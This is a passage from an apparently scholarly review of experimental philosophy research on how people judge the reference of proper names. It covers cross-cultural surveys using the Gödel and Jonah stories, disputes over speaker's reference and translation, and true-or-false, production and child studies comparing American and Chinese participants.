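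The reasons participants gave are better evidence. Those who said that Emily was right mostly appealed to what she had been taught. One wrote, "We cannot blame the innocent people. From Emily's perspective, she is right." A descriptivist should think that Emily is right without qualification, because her sentence is true. Calling her right from her own perspective suggests that she is wrong from another. People's explanations of their own answers are not always reliable, but these are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese participants took "Flint" to refer to Basil.

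Michael Devitt rejected the appeal to perspectives. He argued that "Is Emily right?" is a clear question about what happened, not about what anyone believes, just like a question about whether it rained on a certain day. In his view, Chinese participants called Emily right because she could not have known better and so was blameless. Li (2023), in *Cross-cultural variation and perspectivalism*, replied that people cannot judge whether Emily is blameless without considering what she knows. Some participants had also told Li that they felt torn, because Emily seemed right in one sense and wrong in another. If either Devitt or Li is right, a "yes" answer does not show that the participant is a descriptivist, although Li has since used the same data to argue that names have two uses.

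Perspective-taking might also explain why the Hong Kong students in 2004 mostly gave descriptivist answers to the Gödel stories but not to the Jonah stories. In a Jonah story, the pupil who mentions Attila believes that he was a real king. A student who took the pupil's point of view would have a reason to reject "a fictional person", which leaves the real nobleman. Perspective-taking would thus favour descriptivist answers to the Gödel stories and causal answers to the Jonah stories. Machery and colleagues did not test this, and their own explanations of the Jonah result remain possible.

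It is harder to say how much of the difference in earlier surveys came from perspective-taking. The gap in Li's original version was 58 percentage points, twice the gap on the Gödel story in 2004. People are probably more likely to take a child's point of view when asked whether she is right about what she learned at school than to take John's when asked about him and a mathematical theorem. Li's samples were also small, and the Americans were on average more than ten years older than the Chinese participants.

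### The dispute over speaker's reference

Machery and Stephen Stich argued in 2012 that the original question could only be about semantic reference. The story does not describe any particular remark by John, so participants have no way to work out his intentions.

Heck tested this argument with a story about a girl named Grace. Her neighbour Bob falsely claims to have been a professional baseball player. Grace has never met Lily, a woman in the same apartment complex who did play professionally. Heck asked 39 students in an introductory logic class whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". Like the Gödel story, this one includes no particular remark by the speaker. The phrase fits only Lily, but 38 of the students chose Bob, and 22 of those 38 said they couldn't really see why anyone would choose Lily.

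This is a good reply to Machery and Stich. The students must have been thinking about whom Grace had in mind, although the story contained no remark of hers to interpret. But they chose the person Grace had heard about, not the one who fit the description. If participants treated John the same way, they would choose Gödel. The experiment therefore shows that people can take the question to be about speaker's reference, but not that this leads them to choose Schmidt.

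In 2015 Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch tried to remove the ambiguity, which Deutsch had earlier raised as an objection. They asked whom John is actually talking about "regardless of who he intends to be talking about". The results hardly changed. Heck was not persuaded, because even when people are told to ignore John's intentions, the question is still about what he does with the name and not about the name itself.

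To check, Heck gave 43 first-year students a story in which Alex and Toni see a man next door and mistake him for their neighbour, Smith. The man is really Jones, whom Smith has hired to clean the pool. Alex asks, "What's Smith doing?" Heck asked the students whom Alex was actually talking about, regardless of whom Alex might intend, and 23 chose Jones. The semantic referent is Smith, so the rewording did not make everyone consider semantic reference. It may still have helped, since 20 students chose Smith. But Heck did not ask another group the simpler question about the same story, so we can't tell how many would have chosen Smith anyway.

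Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch also tried changing the story so that the ambiguity would not matter. In this version, John tells his roommate that Gödel probably won a huge number of awards from mathematical societies. Schmidt died before anyone heard of the theorem, so only Gödel could have won the awards. The researchers reasoned that John must intend to talk about Gödel. Participants thinking of speaker's reference should therefore give the causal-historical answer, and any remaining descriptivist answers should reflect judgments about semantic reference. Among the American participants, 74% chose the causal-historical answer, as did 56% of the Chinese participants.

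Heck objects that John can have several intentions at once. He may intend to talk about both the person who published the theorem and the person who proved it, because he believes they are the same man. A participant who considers the second intention more important could still choose Schmidt while thinking only of speaker's reference. Guirado (2020) similarly suggests in *The Ambiguity Problem in Experimental Semantics* that John might wrongly assume that whoever discovered the theorem also won the awards.

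Heck is right that the awards do not settle whom John has in mind, but they make Gödel a more natural choice. The cultural gap on the Gödel story was 29 percentage points in 2004 and 18 in this study. If the researchers' reasoning were sound, speaker's reference would account for perhaps a third of the original gap, although the two figures come from different samples. If Heck is right, some of the remaining 18 points could also come from speaker's reference.

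The best answer to Heck is that an ambiguity found in every population does not explain a difference between populations. For it to do so, East Asian participants would have to think of speaker's reference more often than Western participants, or focus on a different intention of John's. Heck does not claim to have shown either, and mentions only Simon Cullen's suggestion that people in collectivist cultures may be more sensitive to the conversational cues in a survey.

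Guirado offers several reasons for expecting such a difference. One is that East Asian respondents are more likely to notice when an answer would be redundant. The story uses "Gödel" for the man who took the manuscript, so it may seem too obvious to say that the name refers to him, and a respondent may conclude that the question is about something else. Another reason is courtesy. The story says that Schmidt "actually" did the work, and a polite respondent might take this as a hint about the answer the researchers prefer. But courtesy could also have the opposite effect, since a respondent who wanted to agree with the researchers could use the name as they do in the story. Guirado draws these ideas from general research on surveys and does not test them on the Gödel story.

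Heck's most serious doubt is whether people without philosophical training grasp semantic reference at all. If they don't, all the answers to the Gödel question, including the causal-historical ones, might be about speaker's reference. The surveys would then support neither descriptivism nor Kripke's view. Rewording "talking about" again is unlikely to resolve this doubt, because participants would still need to understand the distinction that Heck doubts they grasp.

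### Controlling several factors together

Most of these experiments addressed one ambiguity but did little about the other. Sytsma and colleagues, for example, did not specifically control for speaker's reference in their Japanese study, although they thought the narrator's-perspective questions might help with it.

Beebe and Undercoffer (2016) controlled for several factors at once, including point of view and anchoring (the tendency of people's later judgments to shift towards information they saw earlier). They still found differences both between and within the cultures.

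This makes it less likely that the cultural difference comes from one badly worded question. But Li's Chinese participants who gave descriptivist answers usually explained them by what the speaker knew, which is a reason not to treat the remaining descriptivist answers as judgments about names. The perspective ambiguity is better supported as an explanation than speaker's reference, because it has a large effect on American answers and Li's participants described it in their own words. Speaker's reference probably affects some answers too, but there is little direct evidence that it affects East Asian participants more.

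## The language of the questionnaire and the description in the story

The Hong Kong students in the 2004 survey read the stories in English, which was not their first language. Later researchers translated the stories, but the English answer options rely on the word "the", which Chinese and Japanese lack. It is also unclear which description people attach to "Gödel" in the story. If it is "the man credited with the proof", even a descriptivist would choose the man who took the manuscript.

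### Cantonese speakers and the Shakespeare story

Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists?*, tested people in their own languages with three new stories. English speakers read them in English, and immigrants from a Cantonese community in Southern California read them in Cantonese. Lam asked whom a name referred to and whether a sentence containing it was true. He did not find the kind of difference reported in 2004, and suggested that the Hong Kong students' command of English, rather than their view of names, might explain their answers.

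One of Lam's stories is about a group of people whose only belief about Shakespeare is that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In the story, a German named Spencer wrote the play and died before it came out, and Shakespeare published it as his own. Participants had to say whether these people are talking about Shakespeare or Spencer when they use the name "Shakespeare". The Cantonese speakers tended to choose Shakespeare. So did most of the Americans, although a sizeable minority chose Spencer.

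Lam had changed both the language and the story. Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic intuitions*, changed one at a time. They gave students in Hong Kong the original Gödel story in standard written Chinese, and gave other participants there the Shakespeare story in English. To check the wording, they also made their own English translation of Lam's Cantonese text. The table shows how the Hong Kong participants answered, with the 2004 result for comparison.

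| Story | Language | Participants | Causal-historical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | English (2004) | 41 | 29% |
| Gödel | Chinese | 71 | 39% |
| Shakespeare | English | 19 | 95% |
| Shakespeare | English, retranslated from Cantonese | 10 | 100% |

The answers depended far more on the story than on the language. This is strong evidence against the idea that the Hong Kong students gave descriptivist answers only because they were reading English. Language could still have a smaller effect. The gap of 10 percentage points between the two versions of the Gödel story could easily be due to chance, but with so few participants the true gap could also be twice as large.

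Machery and colleagues compared the 71 students with 82 Americans who read the Gödel story online in English. Sixty-two percent of the Americans gave the causal-historical answer, and the difference between the groups was significant. But the groups were not well matched. The Americans were almost 34 years old on average, and only a quarter were men.

### Why the two stories produce different answers

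Machery and colleagues argued that a descriptivist might well choose Shakespeare in Lam's story. Most people in the Gödel story who have heard of Gödel know only about the theorem, whereas only one group in Lam's story knows so little about Shakespeare, which implies that other speakers know more. A descriptivist could therefore use the fuller description that most speakers have, including *Hamlet*, *Macbeth* and the sonnets. Shakespeare still fits most of that description, because only one of the plays credited to him in the story is not his.

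They also objected to Lam's answer options, which were the names "Shakespeare" and "Spencer". It is hard to deny that people who say "Shakespeare" are talking about Shakespeare when the question itself calls him that. The original Gödel question avoided this problem by describing the two men. But Ludwig had pointed out that the original story also calls the man who took the manuscript "Gödel". Machery and colleagues replied that descriptions in the question signal that the answer is still open.

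Both explanations are reasonable, but neither had been tested when it was proposed. The second also has to allow for the Americans who chose Spencer despite the wording of the options, which may have encouraged the other answer but did not force it.

Lam had another explanation for the 2004 result. Some names, such as "Jack the Ripper", are meant as shorthand for a description. If the Hong Kong students took "Gödel" to be such a name, they would answer that it referred to Schmidt. Machery and colleagues replied that to treat "Gödel" this way is to have a descriptivist intuition about it, so the cultural difference would remain.

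That reply overlooks the possibility that someone who accepts Kripke's account of ordinary names could misread the story as introducing "Gödel" as a label for whoever proved the theorem. Her answer would then be about a different case. But Lam would need evidence that Hong Kong students misread the story more often than Americans, and the results in Chinese give no sign that the students' English was the problem.

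### An answer option without "the"

Translation can remove one problem but introduce another. In *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation in Judgments about Reference* (2018), Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues pointed out that the Chinese and Japanese versions of the Gödel question used bare noun phrases, which have no article. The Japanese noun *inu*, for example, can mean "a dog", "the dog", "dogs" in general or the whole species, depending on the sentence.

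The descriptivist option in the English question begins "the person who really discovered". A word-for-word rendering of the Japanese is "person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the sentence "John is talking about ...", this phrase has at least two readings, and possibly a third:

- **A particular person in the story.** John is talking about Schmidt, whether or not he knows that Schmidt made the discovery. This is the reading the researchers intended.
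- **Some person or other.** John is talking about someone he thinks of as having discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic.
- **A kind of person.** John is talking about the sort of people who discover such things.

The second reading is easier to see in the sentence "John is talking about a perpetual motion machine". This can be true even though no such machine exists, because it describes what John has in mind. In the same sense, John is talking about a person who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. He is not talking about a person who took a manuscript, because he has never thought of Gödel that way. So on this reading the descriptivist option is correct, even if the name "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

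Izumi and colleagues acknowledge that English speakers can also read "the person who really discovered" as a description of what John has in mind. This reading is close to answering from John's point of view, which already affects American answers. The missing article could explain a difference between populations only if it made this reading more common in Japanese or Chinese than in English.

### Two experiments with Japanese students

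Izumi and colleagues rewrote the Japanese options to make them more definite, adding *sono*, a demonstrative roughly like "the" or "that", and the phrase "appeared in the text". They also added clarifying phrases that described Schmidt as "unknown to John" and Gödel as widely believed to have made the discovery.

In their first experiment, 31% of the 111 students who read the bare options gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 50% of the 110 who read options with all the additions. A second experiment, with 1,062 students at the same university, separated the changes:

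| Japanese answer options | Participants | Causal-historical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare noun phrases | 210 | 37% |
| *Sono* only | 211 | 36% |
| *Sono* and "appeared in the text" | 215 | 44% |
| Clarifying phrases only | 215 | 62% |
| All the additions | 211 | 55% |

The demonstrative alone made no difference. Adding "appeared in the text" raised the share slightly, but not significantly. The clarifying phrases had a large effect, and they worked at least as well without *sono* as with it. Izumi and colleagues had expected the options with all the additions to produce the most causal-historical answers. They suggested that those options may have been too long and awkward, though the difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

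These results give little support to the idea that the missing article was the main problem. *Sono* is not exactly equivalent to "the", since it can also go with a plural, but it rules out the reading "some person or other". If many students had understood the description that way, adding *sono* should have changed their answers. Similar clarifying phrases also raised the share of causal-historical answers among Americans, whose questions already contained "the".

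When Sytsma and colleagues gave Japanese students a clarified question, only 41% chose the causal-historical answer, compared with 69% of Americans. Izumi and colleagues used a different translation and found that 62% of participants in Japan chose it. The remaining gap of 7 percentage points between Japanese and American participants is small enough to be due to chance.

They trace the discrepancy to the bracketed sentence "John doesn't know this", which followed the description of Schmidt in the earlier translation. Readers could take "this" to mean the whole statement about whom John was talking about, instead of the fact that Schmidt made the discovery. Izumi and colleagues avoided the problem by putting "unknown to John" inside the description. Their results weaken the claim that Japanese participants give much the same answer whatever the wording.

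This doesn't establish that Japanese and American speakers agree. Izumi and colleagues tested no English speakers, and most of their participants were young men at one university. With the unmodified options, the Japanese share was still well below the American one. The lack of an article in Chinese also can't directly explain the answers of the Hong Kong students in 2004, because they read English phrases with "the". Izumi and colleagues suggest that speakers of Hong Kong English may understand "the" slightly differently, but they did not test this.

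### Norway and Bangladesh

In *Kripkeans of the world, unite!*, Islam and Baggio compared Norwegians and Bangladeshis, running one experiment in English and another in the participants' native languages. Their samples were too small to measure a modest effect of language precisely, but the findings agree with those from Hong Kong. Reading in a second language is probably not the main source of the difference.

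Most surveys give participants two options, so anyone who does not choose the causal-historical answer counts as a descriptivist. Islam and Baggio rejected that label for their participants because speaker's reference accounted for nearly all of the answers that were not causal-historical. They concluded that the cultural variation was real, but that a single, broadly Kripkean account could explain it.

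Their conclusion is plausible, but an account based on speaker's reference is flexible because, as Heck pointed out, John can have more than one intention. To test the account properly, researchers would need to establish whom participants think John has in mind before asking them what the name refers to.

### The man credited with the proof

If some supposed descriptivists are not descriptivists, the opposite mistake is also possible. Ding and Liu (2022), in *Kripke's Gödel case*, argued that surveys count some descriptivists as Kripkeans. People who have learned only that Gödel discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic could associate his name with either of two descriptions:

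- the person who actually discovered it, which Ding and Liu call a description of a brute fact
- the person widely believed to have discovered it, which they call a description of a social fact

In the story, Schmidt fits the first description and Gödel fits the second. A descriptivist who relies on the second would choose Gödel, and the researchers would record a causal-historical answer. (A related worry, that participants use a description which the story has just supplied, led other researchers to run control experiments with words for tools and games.)

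Ding and Liu first asked 82 undergraduates in mainland China to imagine that they knew only about Gödel's theorem, without mentioning Schmidt or the theft. When asked whether they regarded Gödel as the real discoverer or as the person widely believed to be the discoverer, 84% chose the second option. The researchers then asked 37 other students the same question about Bi Sheng, who is credited in Chinese history with inventing movable type, and 97% chose the second option.

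These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A student who is cautious about what she learned in college may prefer the second option without thinking that people's beliefs determine what the name refers to. The Chinese word for "widely believed" can also mean "acknowledged" or "recognized", and calling Gödel the acknowledged discoverer hardly casts doubt on whether he made the discovery.

Ding and Liu then gave the original Gödel story to 115 students in simplified Chinese. Only 28% chose the man who took the manuscript, almost exactly the figure for Hong Kong in 2004. Another 136 students read the same story, but with options that gave a reason for each answer:

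| Whom John is talking about, and why | Share |
|---|---|
| The person called "Gödel", because people widely believe he discovered the theorem | 53.7% |
| The person called "Schmidt", because he really discovered it | 30.9% |
| The person called "Gödel", because that is his real name | 15.4% |

Two more students chose a fourth option, that "Schmidt" was intuitively right, and the researchers excluded them. Ding and Liu counted the first two rows as descriptivist and concluded that only 15% of the students were really Kripkeans.

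The comparison between the two groups does not support their explanation very well. If the original question had simply counted descriptivists as Kripkeans, the new options should have split the 28% who chose Gödel. Instead, the total share choosing Gödel rose to 69%. If the groups were similar, at least four in ten students chose Gödel in the new version but would have chosen "the person who really discovered" the theorem in the old one.

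Some of them may have meant Gödel all along and answered the old question from John's point of view. Others may have responded to the names in the new options, as Machery and colleagues suspected in the Shakespeare story. Because Ding and Liu added the names and the reasons at the same time, we can't tell these explanations apart from their results.

### Is the description circular?

A descriptivist may also be unable to use the social description, "the man to whom people attribute the theorem." Kripke objected that explaining the reference of "Gödel" this way is circular, because people cannot attribute a theorem to a man without already referring to him. Ding and Liu replied that it is not circular, because "refer to" and "attribute to" express different judgments.

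D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, argued that the difference between the verbs does not help the descriptivist. Suppose a descriptivist wants to know whom John's community believes to have discovered the theorem. John would say "Gödel". To find out whom this belief is about, the descriptivist must know whom "Gödel" refers to. But according to the social description, it refers to the person whom the community believes to have discovered the theorem, which is what the descriptivist was trying to find out.

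A description that picks someone out by what people believe about him is not always circular. D'Agruma imagines someone outside a theatre who uses the name "Carl" for whichever actor the audience thinks is performing well. The audience can see the actor, so their belief is about him whatever anyone outside calls him. But John and most people like him have never seen Gödel. Their belief can be about him because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him, but then the causal chain determines the reference.

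Ding and Liu had anticipated part of this objection. They said that people learn most descriptions from others, including the description of Everest as the world's highest mountain. D'Agruma replied that Everest satisfies that description because of its height, not because of anyone's beliefs about it. The man who took the manuscript satisfies the social description only if people's beliefs are already about him.

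Ding and Liu also thought participants were unlikely to notice a hidden causal chain in a minute or two, especially when another option mentioned Gödel's real name. D'Agruma classifies answers by what they presuppose, so he counts everyone who chose the first option as giving a causal-historical answer. On his classification, 69% of the students gave such answers, compared with 15% on Ding and Liu's.

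D'Agruma is right that the social description gives traditional descriptivism no independent way to reach Gödel. But participants may not have worked out what their answers presuppose. A student could think that public opinion determines what a name refers to, even if that view turns out to be circular. Another student could accept the causal-historical account and choose the same option because it explains why John has heard of Gödel. An experimenter could tell these students apart by using a story in which most people's beliefs change after John has learned the name, and asking whether his use of "Gödel" still refers to the same man.

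## Tests of how people use names, including tests with children

In 2009 the philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that the surveys had asked the wrong question. Theories of reference are about how people use names, and someone can use names well while being mistaken about how they work. Experimenters have responded by asking participants to judge whether sentences are true or to write their own. Participants who write their own sentences nearly always use the name for its original bearer. True-or-false answers are more divided, and those of American and Chinese children already differ at age seven.

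### Martí's objection

Participants in the 2004 survey had to judge which of two men John was talking about when he used the name "Gödel". Vignolo and Domaneschi, in *Referential intuitions are still problematic*, summarize Martí's objection that the answers may show which theory of reference a person finds attractive, but not how names in fact refer. Some distinguished philosophers have found descriptivism attractive, so it would not be surprising if some students did too, even while using names as Kripke describes.

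Martí suggested a different ending for the story. The fraud comes to light, and John says it is a sad day because Gödel has turned out to be a thief and a liar. Participants then say what they think of John's reaction, which they can do without thinking about reference. Someone who uses "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem should find the remark absurd, because it insults the victim of the theft, while someone who uses the name for its original bearer should find it reasonable.

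Devitt also called for tests of usage, because he thinks people's judgments about reference are useful evidence only if they are reliable. But Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, correct Martí on one point, which is that participants in the 2004 survey did not need a theory of reference to answer, because it asked whom John was talking about, not what made the name refer to that person. Hansen adds that use and judgment are unlikely to be entirely separate, since the linguistic ability people use in conversation also shapes their judgments about words. An experiment is needed to find out how far the two differ.

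### True-or-false questions

Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly de Blanc (2009) answered Martí with an experiment that used the story of Ivy, the Hong Kong student who has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih determined the times of the solstices. They asked some participants whom Ivy is actually talking about when she uses the name, and asked others to imagine that Ivy says, "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer", and to judge whether this is true.

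Participants know from the story that Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole the discovery. Those who answer "true" have presumably taken the name to refer to the astronomer who really made the discovery, as descriptivism predicts, while those who answer "false" have probably taken it to refer to the thief. Devitt and Porot consider "false" the less informative answer, because someone who could not work out whom Ivy meant might also reject her claim.

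Devitt and Porot nevertheless regard the task as a test of usage. If Ann says that it is snowing and Ben replies "That's true", Ben has in effect said that it is snowing. Likewise, a participant who answers "true" asserts whatever she understood Ivy to say, without needing any opinion about reference. Martí objected that participants still consider someone else's use of the name and never use it themselves. Devitt and Porot accept that the test is imperfect, because the experimenter supplies the sentence that the participant asserts.

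The table shows the percentages of causal-historical answers that D'Agruma reports in *An Experimental Defense of the Causal-Historical Theory of Reference for Proper Names*. The American figures come from a later round of the same experiment.

| Country | Is Ivy's claim true or false? | Whom is Ivy talking about? |
|---|---|---|
| India | 67% | 58% |
| Mongolia | 66% | 56% |
| France | 56% | 48% |
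| United States | 64% | 67% |

None of the differences between the two questions was statistically significant. Machery, Olivola and de Blanc concluded that people's judgments about reference largely match how they use names, and that this use also varies within each country.

These figures only weakly support that conclusion. Different people answered the two questions, so similar percentages do not show that the same person would answer both the same way. In each of the three original countries, the true-or-false question also produced 8 to 10 percentage points more causal-historical answers than the other question. Each gap could be due to chance, but all three go in the same direction.

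Vignolo and Domaneschi asked the same 103 Italian students several questions about a version of the Gödel story in which Mary, a student, says that Gödel was a great logician. Thirty-six students (35%) called her claim true, close to the figures elsewhere. The students then said whose biography they would write if Mary asked them for Gödel's, and what title they would give it.

Of the 36 who had answered "true", 24 would write about the thief and call the book "The biography of Gödel". Only six would write about the real author of the theorem under that title.

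The choice of title proves little, because these students knew about the theft and the story itself calls the thief "Gödel". The choice of subject is better evidence, because it depends on how they understood Mary. Most of those who had called her claim true still took her request to be about the thief, which is hard to explain if they understood "Gödel" as a descriptivist would.

Vignolo and Domaneschi suggest that a participant who answers "true" may be thinking of speaker's reference, taking the real author to be the man Mary has in mind. If so, these students should have written about the real author when Mary asked for a biography. A simpler explanation is that they called her claim true because it was true as far as she knew.

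### Letting participants supply the words

In a production test, participants use the name themselves. Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017), in *Testing the causal theory of reference*, used a task close to this, in which Italian participants read Gödel-type stories and completed sentences about them by choosing from a list of options. The results supported the causal-historical account for names of both people and places, although participants were more inclined to go by speaker's reference for place names.

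Devitt and Porot recruited 256 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 41 who failed an attention check. Each participant read one story and answered one question about it in their own words.

The Gödel-type story was again about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, but Devitt and Porot removed Ivy from it. They also introduced the thief as "a man called 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih'" and did not use the name for him afterwards, because they thought a narrator who did so would be taking Kripke's side. The Jonah-type story was about Ambiorix, whom Belgian schoolchildren know as a warrior who fought the Romans. In the story, he turns out to have been an admired peacetime leader who never fought them, and his friends made up the tales about him.

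Some participants gave their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih, or said what Belgian history books should now say about Ambiorix. Devitt and Porot counted criticism of Tsu Ch'ung Chih as causal-historical, because only the thief deserved it, and praise as descriptivist. Other participants judged whether a sentence was true, or said who the name refers to. The table gives the percentage of causal-historical answers, with the number of participants in brackets.

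| Task | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Ambiorix |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in their own words | 95% (20) | 100% (14) |
| Judging a sentence that is true on the descriptivist account | 95% (22) | 67% (21) |
| Judging a sentence that is true on the causal-historical account | 81% (31) | 96% (26) |
| Saying whom the name refers to | 80% (20) | 92% (24) |

The 67% figure is for the sentence "Ambiorix is a legendary person who did not really exist." Devitt and Porot suspected the word "legendary" had confused people, because it can also be used as praise. When they gave 32 new participants the sentence "Ambiorix did not really exist", 81% rejected it.

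The groups were small. Even 19 causal-historical answers out of 20 are compatible with a true share of only about 75%. Devitt and Porot also discarded eight of the 22 written answers about Ambiorix because they fitted neither prediction clearly. Still, these results are far from the nearly even split in many surveys. (Other researchers later retested the materials with words that are not names, to check whether the stories themselves encourage such answers.)

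### Did participants give the name a new meaning?

Participants had read about the theft before they gave their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. A participant who uses names descriptively could therefore associate the name with "the man who stole the discovery" and call him a thief for that reason. The causal and descriptive accounts would then predict the same answer. Devitt and Porot call this the New-Meaning objection.

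They think it implausible, because a name does not acquire a new meaning whenever people learn something about its bearer. They also argue that participants who recognized two meanings would have mentioned the other one, perhaps by adding that the person formerly known as Tsu Ch'ung Chih made a great discovery, but none of the participants did so.

D'Agruma replies that the name need not acquire a new meaning during the story. The narrator and anyone else who knows about the theft may already associate the name with a different description from the one ordinary Hong Kongers have. Participants learn the name from this narrator, so they might adopt the narrator's description without feeling any need to mention the other one. D'Agruma (2025) has since developed this criticism in *Do the Gödel Vignettes Involve a New Descriptivist Meaning?*

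Devitt and Porot tested the objection by asking 27 more people to write as if they were speaking to a Hong Konger about Tsu Ch'ung Chih. On the descriptivist account, Hong Kongers use the name to mean the man who made the discovery, so a descriptivist would have a reason to use it that way too. Devitt and Porot discarded eight unclear answers, and 17 of the remaining 19 were causal-historical.

Machery objected in 2021 that the description attached to a name may not change with the listener. D'Agruma disagrees, arguing that if two communities use a name differently, someone speaking to a member of one can be expected to follow that community's usage. This seems right for a cooperative speaker, which makes the follow-up the best evidence from production against traditional descriptivism. But the follow-up produced only 19 usable answers, and nobody checked whether participants had adapted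 to their imaginary listener.

### Children in the United States and China

Children cannot easily answer questions about whom a speaker refers to, but even three-year-olds can judge whether a simple statement is right. In *What is in a name?* (2018), Li, Liu and colleagues asked participants for such judgments to find out when the cultural difference begins. They tested 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, aged six and a half to eight and a half, and 47 adults in each country.

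An experimenter read the children illustrated stories in their own language. In one, a dog named Max wins the Super Dog Race but is so excited that he runs on to the North Pole. Another dog, Pickles, finishes second, and the announcer mistakenly declares him the winner. Two children, Tom and Emily, are later taught at school that Pickles won, and they know nothing else about him. When their father asks who won, Tom says Blaze, a third dog, and Emily says Pickles. Participants judged whether Tom and Emily were each right.

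Tom is wrong on either account of reference, so the question about him checks whether participants have followed the story. Emily is right if "Pickles" refers to the dog that fits her description, Max, and wrong if it refers to the dog that was given the name. Each participant judged two statements like Emily's, each in a different story. The table shows how often they gave the causal-historical answer, that the speaker was wrong.

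| Age group | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 37% |
| Adults | 65% | 48% |

The difference between the countries was statistically significant. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between children and adults, and no sign that the cultural gap changed with age, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change. The Chinese adults were almost evenly divided, so calling them descriptivists would be wrong.

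The difference already exists at age seven, so university education, one possible explanation of the 2004 result, cannot be its origin. The difference is also unlikely to depend on how adults understand the phrase "talking about", since nobody asked the children whom Emily was talking about.

In both age groups, the Chinese participants rejected the clearly false control statements about as often as the Americans did, so they were not simply too polite to contradict anyone. Politeness could still have affected their answers when a statement seemed right in one sense and wrong in another.

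Chinese participants may answer differently because they more readily take Emily's point of view, so the experiment does not show that Chinese and American children have different views of names. Li and colleagues considered this explanation, and Li's later experiments supported it. The difference must have arisen before the age of about seven, but the researchers tested no younger children, so they could not tell whether children everywhere start out with the same tendency.

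In sport, the winner is often whoever the officials say it is, so a child who heard the dog race story could think that "Pickles" refers to Pickles and still say that Emily is right, because the announcer declared Pickles the winner. Li and colleagues therefore tested American and Chinese adults with four new stories about acts that don't depend on an official's decision, such as building a hospital or baking a cake. The Americans gave causal-historical answers 90% of the time and the Chinese 34%.

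The meaning of "win" is therefore unlikely to explain the cultural difference. The plots and percentages nearly match those of Li's 2021 study, so the two results should probably not count as independent evidence.

### What participants mean by "true"

Domaneschi and Vignolo argued in *Reference and the ambiguity of truth-value judgments* (2020) that true-or-false questions do not overcome Martí's objection. "True" can mean true given everything the narrator has told us, or true from the speaker's point of view, so these questions have the same ambiguity as the question about John.

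They tested this on three groups of Italian participants, using the dog race. In the first group, 42% said that Emily's claim was true. About three-quarters of those participants chose the explanation that Pickles had not won, but Emily believed he had because her teacher told her so. The others chose the descriptivist explanation, that Emily was using "Pickles" to talk about the dog that really won.

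Domaneschi and Vignolo asked the second group who tells the truth about the real winner, whom Emily's teacher did not know about. Seventy-four percent answered "neither", as the causal-historical account predicts. They asked the third group who correctly reports what the teacher said, and 89% chose Emily.

Devitt denies that "true" is ambiguous, for the same reason he gave in his exchange with Li, and thinks that anyone who answers from Emily's point of view has misunderstood the question. D'Agruma agrees that the word is not ambiguous, but suggests that participants may knowingly read it loosely, out of charity towards a speaker who could not have known better.

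Devitt is probably right about what "true" means, but the data are still flawed, because a "true" answer given out of misunderstanding or charity is not evidence of descriptivism. The problem is less serious for the sentences that Devitt and Porot used, because no character in the story utters them, so participants have no speaker's point of view to adopt. But this also leaves participants freer to use their own description of the thief, as in the New-Meaning objection.

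The explanations the first group chose are not conclusive either. Machery argued that asking people to explain their answer invites them to rethink it. The descriptivist option was also awkwardly worded, and it asked participants to consider how Emily uses a name, which is the kind of reflection Martí wanted to avoid. Some real descriptivists may therefore have chosen the other explanation.

The second group's answers do not have this weakness. Only 18% of the group chose Emily, and some of those people were probably not paying attention, since another 8% chose Tom.

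Domaneschi, D'Agruma and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking evidence for the causal-historical theory of reference*, recorded participants' eye movements and also asked them whether statements were true. People tend to look at what they take a word to refer to, often before they have made a considered judgment, so eye movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on what participants say. The eye movements fitted the causal-historical account, while the true-or-false answers fitted descriptivism.

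The researchers conclude that the two methods cannot both be reliable tests of reference. The conflict alone does not show which one is unreliable, but we should expect it if many people say "true" because they take into account what the speaker knows.

### Comparison with the two-choice surveys

True-or-false questions about what a character says usually give results much like those of the surveys. In the studies by Machery, Olivola and de Blanc and by Vignolo and Domaneschi, and in Li and colleagues' first experiment, between 56% and 65% of Western adults' answers were causal-historical, compared with a pooled 55% to 58% in the surveys. Li and colleagues' four later stories are an exception, as 90% of Americans' answers were causal-historical. With both methods, Americans also give more causal-historical answers than Chinese participants do. This agreement does not show that either method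 measures how people use names, because taking the character's point of view can affect answers to both.

Americans appear less divided in the production tests than in the surveys, and Devitt and Porot's pilot study helps to explain why. In the pilot, participants writing about Tsu Ch'ung Chih used the name for the thief almost as consistently as in the main experiment, but only 53% gave the causal-historical answer when asked whom the name refers to. Devitt and Porot then made one small change to the wording of the story and another to the question, and the figure rose to 80%. When they repeated the new version with about 30 more people, it was 90%.

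This supports a weaker objection than Martí's. With the final wording, the direct question about reference gave much the same result as the production test, so asking people about reference need not be misleading. But answers to the direct question changed with details that should not matter to a theory of names, while people's own use of the name hardly changed. Devitt and Porot did not expect the direct question to do so well and could not explain why it did.

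They tested only Americans but predicted that production tests would find no cultural differences. D'Agruma and Litman Huang gave true-or-false questions about Jonah-type stories to Chinese and Italian participants, and the results supported the causal-historical account. A better test of the prediction would be to ask Chinese participants for their own opinion of the man in a Gödel story. If the cultural difference comes from taking the speaker's point of view, it should largely disappear, because participants would not be judging anyone else's statement.

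## Control experiments with words for tools and games

A high share of causal-historical answers is good evidence for the causal-historical account of names if people give those answers only when they use names as the account describes. Toorman and Haukioja (2024) tested this condition in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* by replacing the names in several well-known stories with words for tools and games. They thought the account was false of such words, but British participants still gave the causal-historical answer most of the time.

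### Why the stories need a control

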